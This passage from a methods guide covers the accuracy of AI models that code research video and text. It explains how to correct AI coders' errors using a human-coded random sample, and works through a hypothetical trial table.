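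The models were good at recognising what was on the screen but worse at recognising what the student was doing, such as scrolling, copying or writing a prompt. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, were 0.88 to 0.94 for telling a chatbot from a web page or a document, and 0.68 to 0.71 for the student's actions. Systems that split the work into several steps raised the best scores to 0.98 for screen content and 0.79 for actions. The models' output sometimes included invented details, particularly when an action was hard to see. Two human experts agreed almost perfectly on the same clips (kappa 0.945).

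An AI coder of this kind could probably estimate how long participants had a chatbot open, but would be less reliable at judging whether they read the chatbot's answer. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. At one picture per second, though, any model may miss a quick copy and paste. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) points out that researchers have to decide how to represent a video before a model can process it, and they need to test that choice as they would test a prompt.

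Overall accuracy can make these systems look better than they are. *VISTA* (2026) tests a model that codes classroom video. The model matched the consensus of five people on 2,013 of 2,160 yes-or-no decisions, or 93%. That figure includes codes that never occurred, and the model's average accuracy across the ten that did was 80%. The method also needs about 32 hours of processing on a specialised chip for each hour of video, so METR's 143 labelled hours would take about 4,600 hours.

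### Correcting the AI with a human-coded sample

Researchers don't have to choose between trusting the AI coder and discarding its work. If people code a random sample of the same segments, the researchers can estimate the AI's average error and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for yes-or-no codes:

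corrected share = AI's share in the full set − average of (AI's code − human code) in the sample

In a hypothetical trial, an AI coder labels 2,000 segments from each arm, giving each a 1 if the participant checked the advice they received and a 0 if not. The AI and a human coder then both label another 200 random segments from each arm on the same scale.

| | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
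| AI's share, 2,000 segments | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| AI's share, sample of 200 | 31% (62) | 19% (38) | 12 points |
| Human's share, same sample | 23% (46) | 21% (42) | 2 points |
| AI's average error | +8 points | −2 points | |
| Corrected share | 22% | 22% | 0 points |

The AI coder counted too many checks in the AI arm and too few in the control arm. Without correcting for these errors, the researchers would have reported a difference of 10 points, with a margin of error of about 3. The corrected difference is zero, with a margin of about 7. The correction depends on sampling both arms, because an error rate measured only in the AI arm would have been wrong for the control arm.

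To calculate the margin, suppose that the AI and the human disagreed on 28 of the AI arm's 200 segments and 16 of the control arm's. The human codes alone would have given a margin of about 8 points, so the 4,000 extra AI codes added very little precision. Researchers can improve the precision by giving the AI's codes less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as the human codes alone. Here the best weights would reduce the margin to about 6 points, roughly the same as having a person code 80% more segments. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that keeping the model's probability for each code, instead of a yes or no, can also affect the precision.

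*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced a related method, design-based supervised learning, which suits regressions and samples that deliberately overrepresent some segments. Suppose a person checks half of the segments that the AI flagged as shortcuts but only one in 20 of the rest. In the method's simplest form, the researchers divide each correction by that segment's chance of being checked, so a false alarm counts as two errors and a missed shortcut counts as 20. The researchers must know these chances exactly, so they can't choose segments to check because they look interesting.

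These corrections guard against false findings but miss more real ones. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and AI codes without correction. Using 100 human codes alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for the uncorrected mixtures. Human coding is therefore the better choice for a trial with a few hundred reflections. AI coding with a correction makes more sense for tens of thousands of chat messages, if the AI agrees closely with the human coders.

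The correction also assumes the human codes are correct. If the people coding the sample share a misunderstanding, it will carry over into the corrected result. For segments that could reasonably be coded either way, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range rather than a single figure. If 22% of segments clearly show a participant checking advice and another 6% are arguable, the share is between 22% and 28%.
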